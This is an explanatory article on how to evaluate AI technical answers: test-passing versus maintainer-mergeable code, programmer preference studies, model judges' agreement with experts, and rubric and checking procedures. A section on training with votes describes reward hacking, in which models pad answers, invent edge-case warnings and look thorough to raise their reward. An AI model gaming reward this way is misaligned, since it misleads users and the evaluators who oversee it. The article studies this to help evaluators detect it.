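METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), 38% of the attempts passed the tests that the projects' own developers had written. The researchers then reviewed 15 pieces of the agent's work by hand and considered none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix work that had passed, compared with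 1.3 hours to do a typical task from scratch.

METR's staff did those reviews themselves. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), they recruited four maintainers from three projects and showed them 296 AI-written changes, without saying who or what had written them. The changes were attempts by five models at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

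The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this as a baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

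The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. By the Wilson formula, the true acceptance rate for human changes could be between about 54% and 80%, so the adjusted score of 50% in the example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR left this uncertainty out of its error bars.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: the code was badly written, it broke something else, or it didn't fix the problem. The tests should have caught the last two kinds of failure, but the maintainers found them by reading the code. Objections to quality are harder to interpret. They can reflect real maintenance problems, but the maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had merged, so they were applying personal standards too.

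METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI changes. But the models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human developer normally could. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

Tests can also reject good work. METR had the maintainers review failed changes for 27 of the problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because their writers meant them to check one particular change, not every possible solution. An evaluator who runs such tests should therefore have an expert read some failures as well as some passes.

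### Do programmers prefer the help that makes them faster?

Besides checking whether a maintainer would merge the code, researchers can measure whether AI help saves programmers time. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 243 programmers, most of them students, who had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI help. The others each had one of seven models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The study measured how long the tasks took and, as an indirect measure of preference, how often programmers accepted a suggestion or copied code from a chat reply.

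Programmers did not always use more of the output from the model that helped them work faster. Those who chatted with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks about 23% faster than those who had the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but they copied code from 27% of its replies, compared with 29% for the smaller model. Programmers using autocomplete accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's. The larger model took about ten seconds to reply in chat, compared with five for the smaller one, and many autocomplete users complained that its suggestions didn't fit their code. Either problem could have made the larger model less popular without slowing people down.

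Mozannar and colleagues' conclusion that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance is stronger than their evidence supports. Neither difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models was statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate and saved the most time, about 78 seconds on tasks that took 400 seconds without help. The mismatch between preference and performance therefore comes mostly from one unpopular model, and all seven models are now old. Accepting a suggestion is also different from choosing between two complete answers.

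The suggestions programmers kept were a better guide to a model's usefulness than the ones they accepted, because people often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it. When Mozannar and colleagues checked again up to a minute later, accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b were more likely to remain in the code than those from CodeLlama-7b, a difference that matched the time savings. Evaluators could likewise ask engineers a month later how much of the preferred answer they still use.

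The programmers using chat also complained about long explanations, and some wanted only code unless they asked for more. A grader paid to study two answers may value an explanation that a programmer with a deadline would skip.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Outside engineering, there is stronger evidence that experts' judgements of a plan can fail to predict how it turns out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea for a study of language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. In an earlier study, experts had scored the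 same ideas as written proposals.

| Average score out of ten | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, after the work | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Experts initially scored the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ideas, but the AI ideas' scores then fell significantly more and ended up lower. When each idea was counted once, the final gap was small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the experts' early preference for the AI ideas didn't last, but not whether the human ideas were better.

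Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. With results, reviewers could see that some methods barely improved on simple ones, cost too much to run or had not been properly compared with others. For example, one AI proposal included ratings by native speakers of several languages, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings.

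Such a promise is easy to write but may be too expensive to keep. An engineering answer can likewise win favor by recommending a full-scale load test that the asker can't afford. Si and colleagues found that researchers had dropped the proposed human ratings from six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Excluding those six didn't change the main result, so impractical promises explain only part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores.

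The study is limited as evidence about technical answers. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, the experts scored ideas instead of choosing between pairs, and the final result was again an expert's opinion, although of finished work. The study also used an old model. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had newer models generate ideas and then carry them out automatically. On one task, the best of 50 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 48.0% to 60.4%. So newer models can produce ideas that work, but the best of 50 is weak evidence of how well a typical idea works, or of whether an expert would have picked out the best one.

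In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research proposals in pairs before anyone carried them out. Their overall preferences closely followed specificity, or how concrete and detailed a proposal was about its methods. It is still unknown whether the more specific proposals would also succeed more often.

### How training on votes can reward false thoroughness

These errors matter more when developers use experts' votes for training. In the usual method, a reward model learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Neither step uses results such as whether a customer paid twice. If graders like warnings but seldom check them, a false warning can raise an answer's score as much as a true one.

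A simple calculation shows when inventing warnings pays. Suppose a warning that a grader believes raises an answer's reward by *g*, while one that the grader recognises as false lowers it by *h*. If graders catch a false warning with probability *p*, adding one changes the reward on average by:

(1 − *p*)*g* − *ph*

This is positive whenever *p* is less than *g*/(*g* + *h*). If the penalty is three times the gain, inventing warnings raises the expected reward unless graders catch at least a quarter of them. If they catch only a tenth, the penalty has to be nine times the gain to remove the incentive. Real reward models don't treat each warning separately, but catching more false warnings or penalising them more heavily still reduces the incentive.

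Recent research has found that models learn to look thorough. "Reward hacking" means raising the reward without improving the answer, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as its most common form. Models pad their answers with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases. In an example from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model ranked a long, many-step answer to a mathematical question above 99.8% of the others it scored, although the final result was wrong and the answer wasn't in the required format. One selected example can't show how common this is.

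Training on written criteria can also cause padding. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model scored better on the criteria after training on them, but language-model judges that compared the answers without the criteria preferred the version from before that training. Human experts might have chosen differently. The criteria rewarded completeness more directly than they penalised wordiness, irrelevance and straying from the facts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes models adding filler to satisfy a requirement for completeness.

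A list of caveats most resembles what *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) calls vagueness. A vague answer sounds comprehensive because it covers many aspects of a topic, but it gives too little detail on any of them. The researchers had a model make answers vaguer, then rewrite the vague versions at about the same length to cover the most relevant aspect in depth. Evaluators could give engineers similar pairs, in which one answer names six risks and the other, equally long, explains a single important risk and how to avoid it. If the engineers usually chose the six risks, their votes would be poor training material.

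This research covers padding and vagueness in general, not invented edge cases in engineering answers. One plausible inference is that models trained on experts' votes would learn to invent edge cases, because a warning about a rare failure is easy to write and hard to check, and a reader who has never seen the failure may assume that the writer has.

### A procedure for checking answers

Evaluators can prevent much of this by checking the answers after the vote. The checker should be an expert who didn't vote and doesn't know which answer won.

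1. **Check the question.** Before reading either answer, decide whether the situation it describes could exist. If it couldn't, the better answer is the one that makes this clear.
2. **List the warnings.** Write down each edge case in both answers as a condition and a consequence, such as "if the command runs inside a transaction, it fails".
3. **Run or calculate what you can.** Execute the commands, put the numbers into the formulas and try to cause each failure that the answer predicts.
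4. **Look up the rest.** Use the documentation for the version the asker has, or ask someone who has dealt with the problem.
5. **Score each warning,** then show the results to the graders and let them vote again.

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that evaluators can test answers by running them in many areas of engineering. Its benchmark has 101 design tasks from nine fields, including circuits, structures and control systems. Each model gives its reasoning and its final design separately, and only the design goes into a simulation or test program, so persuasive writing can't raise the score. The program checks whether the design meets the requirements, not whether it matches a standard solution, because many different designs may work. Every task comes with a design that is known to meet the requirements, so none is impossible. The best model in 2025 passed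 about 34% of its attempts, though newer models may do much better.

For the PostgreSQL question, the checker could score warnings like this:

| Result of the check | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| True and relevant | "CONCURRENTLY fails inside a transaction, so turn off the deployment tool's transaction for this step" | +1 |
| True but irrelevant | "A unique index would reject a customer's second order" (nobody suggested a unique index) | 0 |
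| Too vague to check | "Watch out for performance problems" | 0 |
| Invented | "CONCURRENTLY blocks new orders once a table has more than a million rows" | −1 |
| Couldn't check | A claim about a system the checker can't use | None, but report it |

To test the claim about a million rows, the checker can fill a table with two million rows, start building the index and add an order from another connection. If the order goes through before the build finishes, the claim is false.

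Suppose one answer has two warnings, both true and relevant. Another has six, of which two are true and relevant, two are vague and two are invented. A grader who counts warnings would favour the second answer by six to two. If the grader instead checks each warning, adding a point for each true and relevant one, subtracting a point for each invented one and ignoring the vague ones, the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 0.

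An invented caveat should be penalised at least as heavily as any other false statement, and more heavily if it could cause harm. The claim about a million rows might lead a developer to use the ordinary command instead, which really would stop the shop from taking orders. But the checker should not penalise advice just for being unfamiliar. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) takes similar care in training. A language model looks for flaws that high-scoring answers share and low-scoring ones lack, and describes each so that a judge can check for it in a single answer. The model is told that finding no flaws is better than penalising real quality. Similarly, the checker should not count a warning as invented if nobody could check it.

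Checking every answer may be impractical, so evaluators can check a random sample. The sample should include losing answers as well as winning ones, because evaluators who count invented warnings only in the winners can't tell whether voters favoured answers that contained them.

Waiting for results in use works only for common problems. A shop may run for months before its server crashes just after charging a card. For the payment answers, the checker can cause failures deliberately in the provider's test system by sending two requests with the same key at once, then stopping the server just after it charges a card, restarting it, repeating the request and counting the charges.

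## Using rubrics and language models in place of experts

An expert may need 20 minutes to compare two technical answers, and longer to check every warning. Evaluators who want thousands of comparisons have two options that take less expert time. An expert can write a rubric for each question, listing in advance what a good answer should contain, or a language model can read the two answers and pick a winner in seconds.

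Experts and model judges can also work together. A model judge can compare answers using only the question, or it can also use a reference answer or documents that an expert has chosen. It can also mark each answer against an expert's rubric, so that the expert sets the criteria and the model only checks whether the answer meets them.

*DeepSpecs* used both methods for its questions about 5G networks. For each question, a model drafted a five-point rubric from the reference answer, and experts corrected it. The drafting instructions suggested two or three points for the core of the answer and the rest for key details, technical accuracy and completeness. A model then scored the answers. On questions about why the 5G standards had changed, the new system averaged 3.05 points, an earlier telecoms system 2.48 and a model without search 2.26. A model judge that compared answers directly ranked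 the systems in the same order. But the points all came from the reference answer, so a useful warning that the reference left out would probably earn nothing.

### Writing a rubric that rewards foresight

To reward foresight, an expert can give each edge case its own rubric item, worth the average time lost to that failure. The rubric below is for the payment question. It keeps the invented shares from that example and assumes that some failures take longer to fix than others. For instance, a double charge after a crash takes 200 minutes to fix because the shop has no record of the first charge.

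| What the answer must do | Chance of the failure | Minutes lost | Points (chance × minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a second request from charging the card while the first is running | 6% | 50 | 3 |
| Find out after a crash whether the charge went through | 3% | 200 | 6 |
| Reject an old key that arrives with a different amount | 1% | 100 | 1 |

Both answers handle a plain retry, so only these items distinguish them. Answer A only stores results under a key and scores 0, while Answer B also reserves the key and checks with the provider after a crash, and scores 9. If each item were worth one point, the crash would count the same as the reused key, even though a crash costs six times as much on average.

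The wording of a rubric's items matters as much as their weights. Suppose Answer C repeats Answer A and adds, "Watch out for simultaneous requests, server crashes and reused keys." If the items only require an answer to mention each problem, C scores 10 and beats B, even though a developer who followed C's steps would double-charge customers just as often as one who followed A's. If naming a problem earns a fifth of the points and a working remedy earns the rest, C scores 2 and B still scores 9.

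A rubric also leaves out any problem its author didn't think of. This one has no item for how long to keep the keys, so an answer that explained why 24 hours might be too short would get no credit for it, though an expert comparing two answers could notice the point and reward it. One remedy is to add an open item for "any other problem that is true and relevant". When an answer includes such a problem, an expert checks it, adds it to the rubric if it meets that description, and has every answer marked again.

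The 2026 version of *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues), an engineering benchmark, has both weaknesses in a measurable form. Experts wrote 150 templates for calculation problems in five branches of engineering. A program behind each template calculates the answer and every intermediate value, and a model's score for its working is the share of those values that it states. A model therefore loses credit when it uses a valid method that skips a value, and it gains credit for numbers that match by coincidence. Gull and colleagues estimated that chance could produce up to 17.5% of the expected values in the wrong answers of the four weakest models. They conclude that the score measures how much of the expected route a model writes out, not whether its reasoning is free of error.

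Models can help check a rubric, but Gull and colleagues' experience suggests that experts should approve it. Three model judges screened the templates and, after revisions, passed 147 of the 150. A majority of the experts then rejected 15 of those 147 in their first round, about one in ten. The experts also caught every defect the researchers had planted. They needed six rounds to approve all 150 unanimously. The error rate may not carry over to rubrics, because a template is a program and not a list of criteria. But a faulty rubric item does similar damage because it affects the score of every answer.

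### How often model judges agree with experts

The usual test of a model judge is how often it picks the same winner as an expert. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in health, reported in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared the answers in their own field, and GPT-4 judged both sets. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists agreed with each other 72% of the time.

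Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in both fields. GPT-4's figures all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 25, so each gain may come from a single question.

These models are long out of date, but their explanations are still useful. Szymanski and colleagues asked both the experts and GPT-4 to explain their choices. GPT-4 praised detail more than anything else and often treated the fuller answer as the clearer one. The experts liked detail when it had a purpose. One dietitian preferred an answer because it explained to the client why each food was a good choice. But a psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry. GPT-4 also failed to flag some advice that the experts considered harmful. A judge like this would probably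 choose the fuller of two correct answers more often than an expert would, and it might also reward an incorrect warning.

Twenty members of the public compared the same answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. Validating GPT-4 against ordinary users would have made it seem a much better replacement for experts than it was.

Agreement has varied widely in later tests. The judge that Patwardhan and colleagues built for GDPval, the test of professional work, agreed with experts 66% of the time, and the best judge in Zhao and colleagues' test on SciArena's votes reached 65.1%. The 5G judge reached 92.4%, and a judge in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) agreed with security experts in more than 90% of cases when it had documents to consult.

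| Field or test | Judge's agreement with experts | Experts' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 60% | 72% |
| Dietetics | 64% | 75% |
| SciArena (best judge) | 65.1% | 82% |
| GDPval | 66% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity, without documents | 80% | – |
| Cybersecurity, with documents | Over 90% | – |
| 5G, with a reference answer | 92.4% | – |

### Why the figures differ

Reference material seems to make a large difference, and the clearest evidence comes from the cybersecurity test. Thirty experts wrote 115 open-ended questions on subjects such as network security and the risks of particular commands. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as the judge, disagreed with the experts in 20% of cases without documents and in fewer than 10% with documents that experts had carefully chosen. Levi and colleagues work for IBM and were testing its models, but that doesn't obviously explain why the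 documents helped. This method requires someone with expertise to find the right documents for every question.

Documents probably help because they supply knowledge that the judge lacks. In 2026 research cited by Gull and colleagues, Krumdick and colleagues found that model judges without a correct reference agree with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. A model judge without the manual is therefore a poor choice for assessing answers to an engineer's question about an obscure pump.

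A reference answer can also narrow what the judge rewards. The 5G judge measured accuracy against the reference, so if an answer warned about a problem missing from the reference, the judge could credit the warning only for making the explanation more helpful, or might treat it as an error. High agreement in such a test shows that the judge can recognise an answer close to the reference, but doesn't show that it can recognise when an answer anticipates a problem the reference leaves out.

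A judge's agreement with experts also depends on how closely matched the answers are. For the 5G figure, experts judged 144 pairs again, and most of their disagreements with the judge were about close pairs. In the main evaluation, the strongest system beat plain GPT-4o in 95.4% of comparisons, so on pairs like those, always choosing the stronger system would match the judge's verdicts about 95% of the time without reading the answers. Close pairs are less likely to explain the low figure on SciArena, because a second researcher agreed with the first 82% of the time there. The SciArena judges may have lacked knowledge of the field, or favored different qualities than the researchers did.

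Ties can lower the agreement figure for reasons unrelated to judgement. The 5G judge had to pick a winner. GDPval's scoring gives half credit when one side declares a tie and the other doesn't. If experts called a fifth of the pairs equal, a judge that always names a winner could score at most 90% under that rule, with 80% from the other pairs and 10% from the ties.

A judge can agree with individual experts more often than they agree with one another, so GDPval's 71% agreement among experts is not a ceiling. If there are no ties and experts judge independently, two of them agree 71% of the time when each has about an 82% chance of giving the verdict that most experts would give. A judge that always gave the majority's verdict would therefore agree with individual experts about 82% of the time. By the same reasoning, a judge that agrees with individual experts 66% of the time gives the majority's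 verdict about 75% of the time. That is seven points below a single expert and 25 below a perfect judge, although 66% is only five points below GDPval's 71%.

The choice of expert may matter too, as Hwang and colleagues' comparison of near-experts and question writers weakly suggested.

Newer model judges still miss errors in solutions with plausible results. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated engineering rules in solutions with correct final answers, and none of the four model judges they tested labelled more than about a third of them as errors. In a separate test, an arithmetic checker and a model judge, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro (released in 2026), together found only 36% of the faulty steps that experts had marked in correct answers. The model did better when it was given the value a solution should reach and only had to decide whether the solution had reached it. Experts reviewed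 the cases it had marked as reaching the value, and 83 of their 98 readings confirmed its decision.

A rubric can include narrow questions with definite answers, such as "Does the answer reserve the key before charging the card?" A model is more likely to get that right than "Which answer shows more foresight?" The expert who set the points has already decided how much the reservation matters.

### When model judges agree with one another

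Model judges may agree with one another because they share a bias, though some evaluators take agreement among several judges as a sign that the verdict is sound. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this with answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five model judges scored each of 1,182 answers on three criteria. The researchers then calculated correlations between the scores. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in step and 0 when they are unrelated.

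| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On language and made-up content, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as people's agreement with one another. On the task's requirements, which someone could check, it was 88% as high. Mukherjee and colleagues classed made-up content as a subjective criterion. An engineer would probably regard it as a matter of fact, though it can be hard for a judge to check from the answer alone.

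A simple model shows why adding judges doesn't solve this. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

score = *h* + *s* + *e*

Here *h* is what people value, *s* is a preference that all the judges share, perhaps for answers that look thorough, and *e* is the judge's own error. Let their variances, which measure how much each part varies between answers, be 1, 1 and 2. Averaging *k* judges shrinks the variance of *e* to 2/*k* but leaves *s* as it was, so the correlation between the average and *h* is:

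1 / √(2 + 2/*k*)

This is 0.50 for one judge and 0.65 for five. It stays below 0.71 with any number of judges, because they all share the same preference.

The real scores followed this pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average score of two people and reported the results as angles, which convert to correlations. For acceptable language, one judge had a correlation of about 0.25 and five judges together about 0.38. The projected limit for any number of similar judges was about 0.40, still below the 0.43 that a third person reached. On the task's requirements, however, two judges together did slightly better than a third person.

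The gap was wider on the health questions, which included 2,430 pairs of answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.445 between model judges and 0.128 between model judges and people. When GPT-5.5, released in 2026, scored single answers on the same subject, its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with people's scores. But the human scores came from a merged pool of 15 people, so nobody can calculate how well those people agreed with one another, and disagreement among them may explain some of the weak agreement with the models.

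The study had no engineering questions, and only one of its three criteria was checkable. The gap also varied between languages and nearly vanished in Telugu. The study still gives a good reason not to treat a panel's agreement as proof. Even if the three language models that judge GDPval-AA v2 all agreed, experts might vote differently. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend holding out one person at a time, comparing both that person and the panel with the remaining people, and trusting the panel only if it matches them about as well as the held-out person does. If the panel fails this test, they suggest showing the judge some examples that people have scored instead of adding more judges.

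### AI and human peer reviews

The best-known recent use of a model judge is in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a Harvard working paper that compared reviews of unpublished research papers. Peer review depends heavily on foresight, since a good reviewer points out problems the author has not noticed.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside specialists to review drafts before authors submit them to a journal. It reviewed them once with only the human reviewers' instructions and once with a tailored prompt and web search. The specialists had written 134 reviews of the same manuscripts, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

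King and Worthington chose GPT-5.5 as the model judge because it came from a different company than the model that wrote the reviews. Before comparing two reviews, the judge selected which of seven areas, such as methods or figures, were relevant to the manuscript, so figures did not count when a paper had none. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

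The judge preferred the review from the AI version with web search in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice depended on the order of the reviews. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that one of the paper's figures appears to show 134 out of 134 and that the paper doesn't explain the difference. The judge based its overall verdicts on the reviews alone, but when it later also had the full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

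The human verdicts were fewer and slightly less one-sided. Three former journal editors each compared ten randomly selected pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87%. They hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism sounded useful but couldn't easily tell whether it was right. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors also didn't know an AI had written one review in each pair.

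The editors' choices support the judge's overall conclusion, but they barely test whether it can tell a better review from a worse one. If the judge chose the AI review in every pair the editors saw, it agreed with them 87% of the time, but a program that always picked the AI review would agree just as often. Cohen's kappa would be zero for both. A proper test would need more pairs in which experts preferred the human review.

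King and Worthington checked for biases that could have favoured the AI reviews. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. A separate check compared claims in the human reviews and in the AI reviews written without web search against the manuscripts. It found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). This is better evidence than the judge's near-unanimous preference, because whether a claim about a manuscript is true doesn't depend on how fluently it is written.

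The study doesn't show whether the papers improved, because nobody tracked what their authors changed. King and Worthington also disclosed that they had helped to create and run rapidPeer, although EconoTimes notes that they replied that the findings don't favour the service. Other comparisons are closer. In a Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) benchmark of 78 papers, expert scientists judged every point in each review, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of the papers. The two results don't contradict each other, because the CMU benchmark tested an older model against the best available human reviewer for each paper. The judges' tasks also differed, since the CMU scientists decided whether each criticism was useful rather than which review they preferred as a whole.

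### How to validate a model judge

Before relying on a model judge, evaluators can test it on pairs of answers that experts have already compared. The procedure below is for technical answers, and its numbers are invented.

1. **Hold out some of the experts' pairs.** With 300 pairs, use 100 to write and adjust the judge's instructions, and keep the other 200 for the final test. No question should appear in both groups, or the instructions may suit those questions and no others.
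2. **Include correct but shallow answers.** In a good share of the held-out pairs, both answers should be correct but only one should deal with a relevant edge case. Add some pairs in which the longer answer has padding or an invented warning, and some that experts consider equally good.
3. **Run each pair in both orders.** Count a win only if the judge picks the same answer twice. A judge that guesses will still do so half of the time, so consistency alone doesn't show that it is right.
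4. **Give at least two experts the same pairs.** Compare the judge with each expert separately, then compare the experts with each other under the same rule for ties. Comparing the judge with the experts' majority would give it an easier target than any single expert has.
5. **Report the errors by type.** An overall figure can hide exactly the failure that matters.

Suppose the judge agrees with the experts on 161 of the 200 held-out pairs:

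| Type of pair | Pairs | Judge agreed with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| One answer has a clear error | 120 | 114 (95%) |
| Both are correct, but one is shallow | 60 | 39 (65%) |
| One has an invented warning | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 200 | 161 (80.5%) |

Reporting only the 80.5% figure would overstate the judge's usefulness for comparing strong models, because strong models seldom make clear errors and most of their pairs would belong in the second and third rows. With 60 pairs, the judge's true agreement on shallow answers could be anywhere from about 52% to 76%, and on invented warnings it does worse than a coin toss. The evaluator should also check which answers the judge chose when it was wrong. If it chose the longer answer in nearly all of the 21 shallow pairs it got wrong, it is probably rewarding length. If it usually chose the shallow answer, it may lack information about why the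 edge case matters, which a rubric or a manual might provide.

A judge that passes can do part of the experts' work. Szymanski and colleagues suggest using models to eliminate the weakest systems and having experts compare the rest. The work can also be divided by individual pairs of answers, with experts taking those where the judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers, those it rates as close, and those where a wrong verdict could have serious consequences.

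Whether a wrong verdict is costly enough to justify using an expert depends on the expert's price. A comparison that takes 20 minutes at $40 an hour costs about $13. If the judge is wrong on about 8% of the pairs that look easy, and the expert would be right, paying for the expert makes sense when a wrong verdict would cost more than about $167 (13.33 ÷ 0.08). This would justify an expert for comparing two procedures for isolating a high-voltage cabinet, but not for comparing two phrasings of an error message.

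Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, 200 are close or get inconsistent verdicts from the judge, and a wrong verdict would have serious consequences for another 50. Experts should check those 250 and a random 50 of the remaining 750, because the judge can be consistent and wrong. That makes 300 comparisons, which take 100 hours of expert time instead of 333. If the random check finds more errors than the held-out test did, the new pairs are probably harder than the old ones, and experts need to check a larger share of them.

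Evaluators should repeat the test whenever they change the judge or start comparing stronger systems. They may also need to repeat it when they have changed nothing, because Mukherjee and colleagues warn that companies can alter a model without changing its name or telling its users.
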